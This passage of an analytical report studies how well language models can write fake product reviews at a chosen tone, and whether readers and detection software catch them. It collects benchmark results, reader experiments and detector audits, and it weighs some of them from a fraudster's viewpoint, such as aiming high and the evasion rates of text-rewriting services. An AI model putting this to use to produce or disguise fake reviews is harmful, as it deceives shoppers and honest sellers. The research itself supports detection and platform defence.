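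| Method and model | Reviews: error | Reviews: correlation | Reviews: accuracy | Stories: error | Stories: correlation | Stories: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in prompt, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 0.55 | 0.14 | 37% | 0.56 | 0.15 | 37% |
| Number in prompt, Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0.44 | 0.53 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.65 | 55% |
| Number in prompt, GPT-4o mini (hosted) | 0.42 | 0.48 | 49% | 0.44 | 0.53 | 54% |
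| Number in prompt, Qwen3 (32 billion) | 0.35 | 0.66 | 58% | 0.32 | 0.76 | 65% |
| Number in prompt, gpt-oss (120 billion) | 0.31 | 0.74 | 64% | 0.30 | 0.79 | 66% |
| Fine-tuned to follow a number, Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 53% | 0.43 | 0.44 | 49% |
| Fine-tuned with sentiment tokens, Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 0.30 | 0.64 | 67% | 0.21 | 0.74 | 75% |
| Activation steering, Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 0.54 | 0.17 | 36% | 0.56 | 0.18 | 39% |
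| SENSESHIFT (149 million) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 66% | 0.26 | 0.77 | 69% |
| SENSESHIFT (395 million) | 0.26 | 0.71 | 69% | 0.20 | 0.79 | 78% |

A program that ignored the request and always wrote a neutral sentence would have an average error of about 0.52 if the targets were spread evenly over the 21 steps. Steering did no better on reviews, with an error of 0.54, and prompting the smallest open models was about as bad. Prompting improved steadily with model size, and gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights, came close to the models that had special training.

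The sentiment tokens accounted for much of the improvement. The same small Gemma model had an error of 0.55 with a prompt, 0.43 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.30 with the tokens, matching a prompted model sixty times its size.

Oddly, the larger SENSESHIFT model did far better on reviews when trained on stories (error 0.15, correlation 0.85, accuracy 85%) than when trained on reviews (0.26, 0.71 and 69%). One likely reason is that the story collection was much larger, with about 4.4 million texts against about 250,000 in the review collection. But the story-trained model also did better on reviews than on stories, which the amount of training data doesn't explain. The results table also repeats identical figures for different models in a few places. These look like copying errors, so small gaps between rows should be given little weight.

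The new sentences were also smoother than the ones they replaced. For the larger model, trained on reviews, perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model) fell from about 262 for the original review sentences to 58 for the replacements. Real Yelp customers write things like "best best best best food", so matching the requested tone doesn't make a sentence look typical of what they post.

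### What an error of 0.3 looks like

Under VADER's published word scores and formula, "The lamp is okay" scores about +0.23, "The lamp is good" +0.44, "The lamp is great" +0.62, and "The lamp is great and I love it" +0.85. A miss of 0.3 is somewhat larger than the step from "okay" to "good" and smaller than the step from "okay" to "great". A seller who asks for the tone of "good" might get something nearly flat or something more positive than "great".

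Readers don't know what tone the seller requested, so they can notice a single miss of this size only when it clashes with something else on the page. Three lukewarm sentences under a five-star rating look a little off, and so does a delighted sentence in a measured four-star review. If the target is near neutral, a miss of 0.3 can also turn faint praise into a mild complaint.

Errors in separate sentences partly cancel out if they are independent. The median Yelp review in the study has five sentences, so if each independently missed the requested tone by 0.3 on average, the review's average tone would miss by only about 0.13. But the undershoot in Kim and Khalid's test doesn't cancel out, because the errors are in the same direction.

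If sentiment from -1 to +1 corresponds to Knapp's quality scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.3 in sentiment is an error of 0.15 in quality. With 10% fakes and aware readers, fakes range from 0.76 to 1 in quality, or from about +0.5 to +1 in sentiment. A review aimed at 0.8 that lands at 0.65 falls below this range, so the shopper believes it, but it raises the chance of a sale by only 0.15, compared with 0.26 for a fake within the range. A review that lands too high, at 0.95, is still as effective as intended, because every review in the range raises the chance of a sale equally. An imprecise writer can therefore allow for error by aiming a little high. Prompted gpt-oss seems precise enough for that, especially since its error shrank steadily as the target became more positive.

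All the leading models in the test had their largest errors at strongly negative targets. SENSESHIFT's error reached 0.72 when the target was strongly negative and the gap to fill was long. The training text explains much of this, since VADER rated only 0.3% of the stories and 4.3% of the Yelp reviews as negative overall. A seller who wants to attack a competitor therefore gets text that matches the requested tone less closely than one who wants to praise a product.

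Changing the tone can also change the facts. In one demonstration, the story-trained model edited a real hotel review that called the room small and said it had no microwave, fridge or coffee maker. The positive version said the hotel had everything a guest might need. The negative version included the line "Poor people have to suffer in this bad place." Both versions had the requested tone, but a careful reader would question the negative one.

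### One scorer, and models that did not see its scale

VADER both labelled the training text and scored the results. A trained model had seen thousands of examples of text that VADER scores at +0.6, while a prompted model had to infer what that score meant, so part of the trained model's advantage comes from familiarity with VADER's scoring. VADER also misses praise that contains no emotional words. "I've already ordered a second one" is strong praise from a lamp buyer, but none of its words are in VADER's word list.

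VADER gave the Yelp reviews an average score of +0.15, while RoBERTa, a neural network, gave them an average of about -0.02, with scores spread about three times as widely. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) reports that classifiers of RoBERTa's general type miss how strong an emotion is, and that open models fine-tuned on intensity ratings do better.

Human ratings were less decisive than the program's. Eight annotators compared SENSESHIFT with the token-trained Gemma model on 100 documents, without knowing which was which. For tone, they preferred SENSESHIFT 31% of the time and Gemma 28%, liked both equally in 28% of cases, and rejected both in 12%. On the reviews alone, they preferred SENSESHIFT 36% of the time and Gemma 26%. They found the two equally fluent in 85% of cases.

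Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, reran twelve systems on the same test sets, using three sentiment classifiers where many papers use one. The results differed substantially from the published figures, and most were worse, which is a general reason for caution about such figures. The sentiment test covered only positive versus negative, which is easier than hitting a requested number.

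Because of memory limits, Masoudian and colleagues could train and steer only models of up to 3 billion parameters. They only prompted the larger ones. The test therefore doesn't show how gpt-oss would do with sentiment tokens, and there is a fair chance it would beat everything in the table.

### Does steering work better elsewhere?

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, got clearer results than the 0.54 suggests. They steered Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models on 130 neutral prompts, and the measured pleasantness of the text rose and fell steadily with steering strength. On Llama, it moved by at most 0.75 in either direction on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 0.4 on a scale from -1 to +1, so steering covered well under half of the range.

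Changing the emotional intensity of the text had almost no effect on how positive it was, but making the text more positive also made it more excited. A seller who wants warm but calm praise would have to correct for the added excitement.

Steering can shift tone but is weaker at hitting a chosen value. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by training a small predictor to estimate, from an unfinished text, how intense the finished text will be. The method adjusts the model's internal state towards the target as it writes. The paper reports high accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

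Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) suggest in *Steer Like the LLM* that plain steering tends to lose to a prompt because a prompt changes the internal state a lot at some words and hardly at all at others, while the standard formula adds the same push everywhere. When they let the strength vary from word to word, steering compared favourably with prompting on two benchmarks. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that some entries in the list of numbers help and others do harm. On a yes-or-no question task, adjusting a single well-chosen entry beat adjusting the whole block. Neither result is about the tone of reviews.

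Steering a model harder can make its text less coherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026), three raters scored steered text for coherence on a scale of up to 10. Text steered towards joy averaged 8.45, while text steered towards anger averaged 2.43 and became profane. This fits the weaker results at the negative end in the SENSESHIFT test, though the method is different.

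### Formal or casual, with the same verdict

A review can be positive and chatty or positive and stiff, and sellers who order in bulk need variety. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, tested whether steering can change the manner and leave the verdict alone. They wrote up 221 invented events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation, each with a good and a bad outcome and in several manners. From these they extracted a direction B for positive against negative and a direction A for each manner. They then removed from A whatever part pointed along B:

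a = A − (A · B) B

Steering a model by adding to its internal state should change only the manner of its text, and on Llama it did. A model judge that didn't know which text was steered found the steered version closer to the target manner in 92.8% of 608 comparisons, and 150 of 152 outputs (98.7%) kept the original verdict. A second judge from a different company agreed. Moving restrained text towards enthusiasm was harder than moving text between formal and casual, with 29 ties in 160 comparisons.

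The researchers tested only one model at writing, had it produce single sentences, and kept the strength fixed. The result shows that manner can vary largely independently of verdict. It does not show whether a user could ask for, for example, a slightly casual review and get one.

There is similar evidence for output-level control. An and colleagues tested control of reading level and politeness, each with three classes and no targets between them. On Llama 3.1-8B, their method put 84.5% of texts in the right reading level, compared with 37.1% for a prompt, and 77.2% in the right politeness class, compared with 56.7%. However, they used versions of the model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so the prompts were bound to do badly. Accuracy on reading level was highest at a moderate bonus.

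### Two qualities at once

A believable fake review has to get the praise, the register and perhaps a little humour right at the same time. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked three open models of 11 to 14 billion parameters for text at five levels of one quality, then added a second quality with its own level. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, ranked the results, so the scores show whether the texts were in the right order, not whether the steps between levels were even.

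Models usually got the order of levels right when they had only one quality to control. Asked to turn structured data into prose at five levels of humour, Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.94 out of 1 and Qwen3 scored 0.90. When the prompt also set a random level of persuasiveness, Gemma 3 fell to 0.79, Qwen3 to 0.81, and Llama 3.2 from 0.73 to 0.17. Clarity was hard to control even on its own, and Llama scored about zero for it when writing arguments.

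Access to the weights offers another way to control tone. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation Yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, fine-tune copies of a model towards different extremes and blend their parameters in chosen proportions. The text changes predictably as the blend changes, and most qualities interfere little with one another. Samuel et al. (2025), in *CIE*, found that a continuous signal controlled length better than prompting with examples or training on separate labels. Unlike length, tone can't simply be counted, so measuring how well a model controls it still depends on the scorer.

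### Other languages

A seller in Jakarta or Nairobi needs reviews in the local language, where tone control is much weaker. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) tests three small open models in eleven languages, using a steering direction built from lists of positive and negative words. A text counted as a success only if it had the right sentiment and stayed in the right language. Gemma 3 succeeded 94% of the time in English, 82% in Indonesian and 38% in Javanese. Qwen3 succeeded 45% of the time in English and 2% in Hausa.

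At higher strengths the text often became nonsense. The researchers think a push calibrated for English overwhelms the weaker internal signals the models use for less common languages. Adding words from all eleven languages to the lists helped a little. For Basque in Gemma 3, for example, the result rose from 55% to 61%.

These models again had no instruction training, and the test measured only whether the text was positive or negative. A modern chat model may write good praise in Javanese if simply asked. The study shows that steering is not an easy way to produce positive text in Javanese.

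### Newer open models

There is much less evidence for recent models. Gemma 3, Qwen3 and gpt-oss all date from 2025. The newest open model in these tests is Qwen3.6-27B, which appears in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). That paper tests steering for honesty and compassion rather than praise. It finds that steering every word equally makes the text worse as the strength rises, and that more selective steering causes smaller, more controlled changes.

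Larger models did better in the SENSESHIFT test, which suggests that newer models would follow a numerical request more closely, though better chatbots also keep some habits of tone. GPT-4o mini made little distinction between "positive" and "very positive" story endings, drifted towards the positive even when asked for a negative ending, and seldom reached either end of the scale. *DACTYL* (2025), a collection of AI-written reviews, cites an earlier collection in which about 40% of AI-written Yelp reviews read as positive, compared with 30% of human ones. *DACTYL* compensated by giving the models a star rating to match. That is a crude tone control, but stars are the scale that matters on a review site, and in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) the rating was the feature most strongly tied to how well people told real reviews from fake ones.

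### What is cheap, what is rough, and what open weights add

Prompting is a cheap and nearly reliable way to make any reasonably large open model write a positive or negative English review as requested. It can also produce reviews that rank correctly from lukewarm to glowing. Switching between formal and casual wording without changing the verdict also appears dependable, though the evidence is thinner. Large models handle strong praise best, and that is most of what sellers buy.

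Open models can only roughly hit an exact point on the tone scale. The best general-purpose result misses by about 0.3 on average. SENSESHIFT, which was trained on stories, misses by 0.15, but that figure is for single sentences scored by the same program used to train it. Control is even weaker for strong complaints, for two or more qualities at once, and, at least with steering, for languages with little training text.

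Three of the four methods read or change a model's internal state, which most hosted services don't let customers do but anyone can do with open weights. The evidence so far suggests that the gains are mainly smaller models and lower running costs. With sentiment tokens, a 2-billion-parameter model matched a prompted 120-billion-parameter model. A 395-million-parameter model fits in about 0.8 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop can spare. But text was already nearly free for brokers, so making it cheaper barely changes the cost of a fake review.

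Whether open models are more exact than hosted ones is unsettled. The only hosted model in the main comparison was GPT-4o mini, from 2024. Two open models of 20 and 32 billion parameters beat it with prompting alone, with errors of 0.34 and 0.35 on reviews against its 0.42. Masoudian and colleagues say that stronger frontier models may narrow the gap to SENSESHIFT. A current hosted model might well do better than any of the prompted models they tested.

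For a fraudster, the more practical difference is still that the developer of a hosted model can supervise its use, for example by logging requests or watermarking the text. This supervision affects how easily someone can generate a thousand reviews, but it has little to do with how closely each one matches a requested tone of +0.6.

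## Experiments on whether readers spot and believe fake reviews

A fake review written in the requested tone earns a seller money only if shoppers believe it is a customer's opinion and act on it. Researchers have mostly tested these two steps separately. In some experiments, people read a mixture of human and machine text and judge which is which. In others, they shop in a mock store or rate reviews, and the researchers measure how much the reviews influence them.

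### Telling machine text from human text

Weiyao Meng and colleagues, most of them at the University of Nottingham, tested readers directly for *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*. They recruited 300 British adults, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 288. Each person judged the same 50 reviews of home and kitchen products, one at a time, beside a description of the product. Half came from Amazon, and OpenAI's o1, a hosted model, wrote the other 25. The researchers told it to match its tone to the star rating, with enthusiasm at five stars, small criticisms at four, balance at three and unexaggerated complaints below that.

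Participants correctly judged whether a review was real 50.8% of the time. With 288 people, the margin of error is about 0.9 points, so the small edge over guessing may be due to chance. Participants accepted 66% of the human reviews as real and 64% of the machine-written ones. They were 67% confident on average, and more confident participants were no more accurate.

Meng and colleagues count a review as fake if the model wrote it and as real if it came from Amazon. Sellers may have paid for some of the 25 Amazon reviews, so the experiment tests whether readers notice a machine author but can't show whether they would notice a paid human one.

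Readers can also report suspicious reviews, which would raise the removal rate if they could tell fake reviews from real ones. If they flagged reviews at the rates in this experiment and 10% of all reviews were fake, about 10.4% of the flagged reviews would be fake, so the platform would learn almost nothing from the flags.

### Doubting praise and trusting complaints

Fewer participants recognised a human review as real the more stars it had (a correlation of -0.72), while more participants caught a machine review the more stars it had (+0.75). Both results come from participants doubting praise whoever wrote it, which made them look skilled at spotting five-star fakes.

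Aware shoppers in Knapp's model do the same. The habit also means that readers are least on guard against fake complaints. In the laboratory, open models are least accurate at hitting strongly negative tone targets, but a seller attacking a competitor may not need much accuracy if readers seldom doubt a bad review.

### What 25 fakes from one model can show

The study has many readers but few reviews. The 0.9-point margin reflects how much the result might change with different readers of the same 50 texts, but not how much it might change with 25 different fakes. If the share of readers who caught a fake had a standard deviation of 20 points across fakes, which is a guess, the average for a new set of 25 could easily differ by about 8 points.

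The machine reviews were also longer, averaging 66 words to the human reviews' 36. The researchers found that this difference was not statistically significant, but a test on 25 texts per set can reliably detect only large differences. If readers took length as a sign that a review was real or fake, it affected the result.

The experiment supports only the claim that, in early 2025, a good hosted model with careful instructions could write home-goods reviews that British readers couldn't tell from Amazon's. It doesn't show that every model could do this, or that it would work for reviews of hotels or dentists, and it didn't test open-weight models as writers.

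Meng and colleagues also had seven language models classify each of the 50 reviews as real or fake three times. Accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%. The models labelled most reviews real and overall caught about 9% of the fakes, compared with 36% for people. xAI's Grok-3 caught none. OpenAI's o1, which had written the fakes, caught one in 75 attempts. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, caught 31% of the fakes but labelled only 39% of the human reviews real. None of the seven was trained to detect fake reviews, and much stronger models have come out since, so these results are poor evidence about trained detectors.

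### An earlier test with restaurants

Kovács (2024), in *The Turing test of online reviews*, had found much the same with restaurants. The human reviews came from Yelp and dated from 2019, so it is safe to assume that people wrote them. GPT-4 wrote 100 counterparts. Each participant classified 20 reviews and could earn a bonus for getting 16 right. Of 151 participants, 6 earned it, according to *AI Can Write a More Believable Restaurant Review Than a Human Can*, the Association of American Universities' reprint of Yale's account. If everyone had guessed, about one would have earned the bonus, so a few people may have had some skill, although the group was right only about half the time.

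In a second experiment, GPT-4 wrote new reviews based on ten real ones per restaurant, and participants rated each text on a five-point scale from "most likely human" to "most likely AI". Yale Alumni Magazine's *AI gives itself five stars* reports that participants judged 53% of the human reviews and 64% of the machine reviews to be human. In the Nottingham test, machine and human reviews passed as human equally often.

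The two studies agree less on tone. Kovács reports that both kinds of mistake were common whatever the rating or emotional tone, while Meng and colleagues found that the star rating mattered more than anything else they measured. Kovács used more texts, so the strong link with stars in Meng and colleagues' data may partly reflect which 25 reviews happened to be in each set.

The Star's opinion article *The chef is human, the reviewer isn't* (2024) reports that GPT-4's first imitations of Yelp reviews fooled few readers. In that pilot, participants often picked out the human reviews by their misspellings and odd capitals, and Kovács then revised the instructions. The near-chance results are therefore for text that Kovács had improved after testing a first version on readers. The testing and revision add a one-time cost, which a broker can spread over thousands of reviews.

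People spot fakes more easily when the writer doesn't try to disguise them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) studied AI use by paid survey respondents. Human raters suspected 17.9% of answers, and a separate set of detection rules also flagged 80% of those. The paper attributes the raters' success to respondents who made no attempt to disguise the text. Lazy fake reviews are probably easy to spot for the same reason, though the study covered only survey answers.

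### Whether practice or familiarity with AI helps

Participants in the Nottingham study improved slightly as they went along, but their accuracy levelled off at around 51.5% after the 35th review. Nobody told them which answers were right, so they had little to learn from.

Familiarity with AI tools made no measurable difference to how well participants recognized machine-written reviews in either experiment. Meng and colleagues asked participants to rate their AI use on a five-step scale from "never used" to "use professionally", and the average for both men and women fell well short of "regular user". Their sample therefore probably included too few heavy users to show whether such people are better at recognizing machine-written text. Younger participants did somewhat better in both experiments.

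Studies of news articles disagree about whether experience helps readers spot fakes. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that participants could not tell machine-written news from human-written news overall. Their accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items, then fell after about 30 as they tired and began to call everything fake. The paper also reports that people who said they were familiar with fake news did better, whereas *Industrialized Deception* (2026) reports that such people are more suspicious but hardly more accurate. The changes in accuracy in *Can Humans Tell?* are doubtful because the paper's figures conflict. It reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, or about two each, but also a median of 12 per person, and these can't both be right.

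*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) tested fake-review explanations with 166 participants, of whom 40% often suspected that reviews were fake and another 55% sometimes did. If suspicious readers can't tell which reviews are fake, their only defence is to trust all reviews less, which also hurts honest sellers.

### What fake reviews did to choices in a mock shop

Akesson and colleagues measured which products people chose, rather than whether they could detect fake reviews. In February 2020, 10,000 British adults visited a mock shop that looked like Amazon. Each picked a category (headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners), saw five products at the same price, and chose one, with a chance of winning it. Which? had tested all the products. In each category, one was a "Best Buy", one was a "Don't Buy" and three were in between, but shoppers did not see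 these ratings.

The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the shop. In some, the Don't Buy product had a rating of 4.8, nearly one and a half stars more than it had earned, which also moved it up the search page. Some of those versions added fake reviews, adapted from reviews on Amazon, with exaggerated praise and repetitive phrasing. A cruder set of fake reviews included face-cream reviews on the page of an unrelated product and reviewers who admitted to taking a reward. One version added a badge like "Amazon's Choice".

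| What the Don't Buy product had | Chose the Don't Buy | Chose the Best Buy | Average value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reviews and rating | 10.5% | 28.3% | £58.85 |
| Inflated stars | 16.3% | 26.7% | £56.08 |
| Inflated stars and ordinary fake text | 23.1% | 23.1% | £51.70 |
| Inflated stars and crude fake text | 21.5% | 24.0% | £52.67 |
| Inflated stars, ordinary fake text and a badge | 24.7% | 24.6% | £51.69 |

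The last column comes from a separate survey of 1,000 people, who saw full information about the products, including the Which? scores, and said what they would pay. Under the survey's payment rule, nobody could gain by overstating or understating that amount. On average, people valued the Best Buy headphones at about £26 and the Don't Buy pair at about £6. Inflated stars and ordinary fake text together cost the average shopper £7.16, or 12% of the value of a choice made with honest reviews. This is the paper's estimate of $0.12 lost per dollar spent.

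About $0.07 of that came from the text, which raised the Don't Buy product's share by nearly seven points on top of the nearly six that the stars had added. The text is the cheapest part of a fake review, but a seller who buys only star ratings loses about half the effect.

The crude fakes influenced almost as many people as the ordinary ones, and the gap of 1.6 points could easily be chance. This is some evidence against the value of tone control, since shoppers who act on face-cream reviews for a vacuum cleaner don't seem to need polished writing. But the researchers had deliberately kept warning signs in the ordinary fakes too. Nobody in the experiment saw measured, well-judged fakes, so it can't show whether those would persuade more people.

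Fake reviews caused an estimated loss of $0.13 per dollar for people who trusted Amazon reviews and $0.08 for people who said they distrusted them. That gap is rough because the regression's comparison group seems to include people who saw both fakes and a warning banner. Frequent Amazon users lost more than occasional users and spent 30 seconds less on the task. The warning banner cut the harm by 44%, but it mostly moved people from the Don't Buy product to a middling one, not to the best one.

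The loss would probably be smaller in ordinary shopping. Participants weren't spending their own money and had to pick a product, whereas a real shopper who feels uneasy can buy nothing. All seven reviews displayed for the Don't Buy product were fake, about six of them favourable, while on a real page a few fakes appear among honest complaints. On the other hand, real sellers can keep up a campaign for months, and in some categories more than one product in five may have fake reviews.

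All of those fakes were adapted from reviews posted before chatbots. *Authentic or Fabricated*, a 2025 study, tested machine-written reviews. It trained a model on 23,500 reviews and showed 302 people five-star reviews of a restaurant with a four-star average. One group read human reviews, another read polished machine reviews, and a third read machine reviews with human-like errors. All three kinds made people more inclined to visit, with no significant difference between them. With about 100 people per group, a simple comparison could easily miss a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, so the machine reviews may still have been somewhat more or less persuasive than the human ones. The study also measured only stated intention to visit, which takes much less commitment than booking a table.

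### When readers think a machine wrote it

A machine-written review seems to persuade readers about as well as a human one if they believe a person wrote it. *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content* (Knight, Bart and Yang, 2025) examines what happens when readers think a machine wrote the review.

The study first ran 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews of camera products through ZeroGPT, a commercial detector of machine-written text. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, flagged reviews earned fewer "useful" or "helpful" votes than other reviews of similar length, star rating and tone, by about 0.17 standard deviations on Yelp and 0.14 on Amazon. Before the release, flagged reviews did no worse than the others on Yelp and did better on Amazon.

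Many of the flagged reviews were probably written by humans. ZeroGPT flagged about 1.5% of Yelp reviews before ChatGPT existed and 2.3% in July 2023, so perhaps two thirds of the July 2023 flags were false positives. The votes therefore mostly reflect how readers respond to reviews that look machine-written. Readers may have rewarded neat, complete prose until they began to associate it with chatbots and distrust it.

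Knight and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the suspicion, which votes can't do. They had ChatGPT rewrite 25 Yelp reviews and showed 292 people either the originals or the rewrites. They told people either that the customer had written the review or that ChatGPT had. Ratings ran from 1 to 7.

People who believed a customer wrote the review rated the rewrites as highly as the originals. The ChatGPT description alone lowered a rewrite's ratings by 1.6 points for authenticity and 0.7 for persuasiveness. It lowered a human original's ratings more, by 2.5 and 1.1 points. Perhaps human writing reads oddly when it is attributed to ChatGPT. The rewrites kept the substance of real visits, so this test doesn't show whether readers would believe invented details.

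A second experiment, with 587 participants, used only human-written reviews. Each review was described as written by the customer, written by the customer and edited by ChatGPT, or written by ChatGPT. Half of the participants also read that the review was based on a "verified in-person experience". The table gives the change in rating compared with a review described as customer-written without that assurance.

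| Description | Authentic | Helpful | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | -1.35 | -0.84 | -0.88 |
| The same, verified, believers only | -0.30 | +0.07 | -0.06 |
| The same, verified, everyone | -0.78 | -0.36 | -0.46 |
| ChatGPT edited it | -0.71 | -0.64 | -0.70 |
| The same, verified, believers only | -0.26 | -0.13 | -0.25 |
| The same, verified, everyone | -0.60 | -0.42 | -0.55 |

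The paper's headline finding is that verification largely removes the penalty. This is true of the "believers only" rows, which exclude people who saw the assurance but still doubted that the reviewer had been there. The researchers planned this exclusion in advance, but it removes sceptics from the verified groups and leaves them in the others. With everyone included, verification roughly halves the penalty for a review by ChatGPT and reduces it only modestly for an edited one. A platform has to deal with sceptics too, so these figures are the better guide to what a label would do.

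The result still suggests that readers mainly object when they think nobody visited the restaurant. A verified-purchase mark addresses a similar worry, but fake reviews from the refund trade on Amazon carry that mark too. A label that restores trust in honest AI-assisted reviews would also help those fakes.

Sellers don't disclose that ChatGPT wrote a review, so a third experiment left out the descriptions of authorship. It showed 286 people six reviews each from a set of 50, some of which ZeroGPT had flagged as AI-written. Readers were only 6.8 percentage points more likely to think a review was mostly machine-written if it was flagged. Flagged reviews scored 0.18 points lower for authenticity, but not significantly lower for helpfulness or persuasiveness. The gaps were larger when the reader also suspected AI, at 0.89 points for authenticity and 0.36 for persuasiveness. But participants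 gave their opinion about AI after rating the review, so some may have suspected AI because they disliked the review.

The penalty gives sellers a reason to avoid text that sounds like a chatbot, but only a weak one as long as readers guess so badly.

### Whether a little criticism makes praise more persuasive

Sellers might hope that a mild complaint makes a review more credible. According to earlier research summarised by Meng and colleagues, readers find reviews more authentic when they mix praise and criticism, and tend to believe negative reviews more than positive ones. The summary gives no effect sizes and concerns credibility more than purchases.

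A more credible review can still persuade less. Suppose a reader expects a lamp of quality 0.5 on Knapp's scale, and either believes a review completely or ignores it. Praise at 0.95 raises her estimate by 0.45 if she believes it, and praise at 0.75 raises it by 0.25. The milder review is therefore more persuasive on average only if readers believe it more than 1.8 times as often. If more than about 56% of readers believe the glowing review, the milder one is less persuasive even if everyone believes it. Participants in the Nottingham study accepted 64% of the machine reviews overall and a smaller share of the highly rated ones, which puts five-star praise somewhere near that threshold, where either review could be more persuasive.

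A seller can also keep the five stars and moderate only the words, as in the lamp review with the stiff arm. The Nottingham data can't show how well this works, because the model was told to match its tone to its stars. Among the human reviews, recognition was more closely tied to the stars (-0.72) than to the measured tone of the text (-0.41). This may mean that readers react mainly to the rating, in which case softer wording would help sellers less than they hope, but 25 reviews are too few to tell.

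The shopping experiment doesn't fill the gap. Each page of ordinary fakes included one negative review among the raves, and no group saw the raves alone, so the results don't show whether the negative review helped or hurt. Every review in *Authentic or Fabricated* had five stars.

None of these experiments used a machine to vary a review's tone in small steps while holding the star rating fixed and measuring what people bought. The advantage of a well-aimed fake over a crude one is still a prediction from Knapp's model. The closest measurement is the 1.6-point gap between ordinary and crude fakes in the mock shop, but both kinds of fake were effusive.

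## Tests of software that detects fake or machine-written reviews

Readers in the Nottingham test performed so close to chance that their reports would have been almost useless to a platform, and removing fakes therefore falls mainly to software. A detector raises R, the removal rate in the cost formula, but how much this hurts a fraudster depends on what the software detects. Some programs check whether a machine wrote the text, and some search for signs of fraud in the wording, such as a gushing tone or repeated phrases. Others ignore the wording and examine accounts, timing and the reviewers that products share.

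### Software that judges who wrote the text

Developers train most of these detectors on large collections of human and machine writing. The detector gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the user flags everything above a chosen cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more machine writing but also flags more human writing.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open-source one trained on text from GPT-2, an early language model. They collected 1,992 passages written by people before 2020, including 200 Amazon reviews and 100 restaurant reviews, and had four hosted models each write a counterpart of similar length to every passage. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the two kinds of review. For machine-written reviews that the detectors missed, the range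 also covers the four models.

| Detector | Human reviews flagged | Machine reviews missed | Human reviews flagged, under 50 words | Machine reviews missed, under 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5–0.8% | 0–2% | 1.9–2.5% | 0–7% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7–2.2% | 0–4.5% | rejects some texts | rejects some texts |
| GPTZero | 1.0–2.4% | 0.5–7% | 3.0–3.3% | 1.5–20% |
| Open-source | 31–52% | 17–51% | 29–37% | 10–42% |

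Jabarian and Imas found very low errors for Pangram, but they chose cutoffs in a way that makes every detector look better. For each detector and type of text, they used the cutoff with the largest gap between the share of machine texts caught and the share of human texts flagged, and they chose it on the same texts they used to measure the errors. Pangram's best cutoff was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels. A platform couldn't know the best cutoff for its own reviews without a labelled sample of them.

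At a cutoff of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages but probably missed some machine-written reviews. Machine-written restaurant reviews scored only 0.80 to 0.89 higher than human ones on average. If nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, Pangram missed roughly 11% to 20% of these reviews and 4% to 9% of the machine-written Amazon reviews. These percentages are this report's own estimates, but together they imply about as many misses as Jabarian and Imas report at that cutoff. The false-positive rate is less certain for reviews than for the whole collection, because the test included only 300 human reviews. The true rate for reviews could still be about 1%.

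Tests on short texts are the most relevant to review sites. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) found that 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews averaged 33 words, while the human-written Amazon reviews in the audit averaged 80. The samples of short reviews were small, with about 30 restaurant reviews from each source, so one more miss changes a rate by more than three percentage points.

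Jabarian and Imas also ran every machine-written text through a commercial service that rewrites AI text to sound human. Pangram still caught at least 95% of the rewritten reviews, while GPTZero missed more than half. Originality.ai fell in between.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on newer models. It used passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. The detectors missed at most 1% of the text that models wrote from a short request, but 10% to 18% of the text in which models imitated a particular author. For imitated blog posts, the closest of the three genres to reviews, Pangram missed 4%, GPTZero 6% and Originality.ai 19%. Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human passages as machine-written, and Originality.ai flagged 4%.

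A detector can also do well on one model's text and badly on another's. In the 2025 audit, Originality.ai missed 3% of the texts by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37% of those by Claude Opus 4 at a cutoff of 0.5. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) argues that new models appear too fast for anyone to collect sample reviews from each, and tests its proposed detector on reviews by a model absent from the training data. Open weights make detection harder, since anyone can retrain a model into a version that no detector's developer has seen. Both audits used only hosted models, so neither measures how much such retraining affects detection.

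Price is not an obstacle to screening reviews. Pangram's list price for checking a review of under 50 words is about $0.0015. At that rate, checking the roughly one billion reviews posted on Google Maps in 2025 would cost about $1.5 million.

### How good any text detector can be

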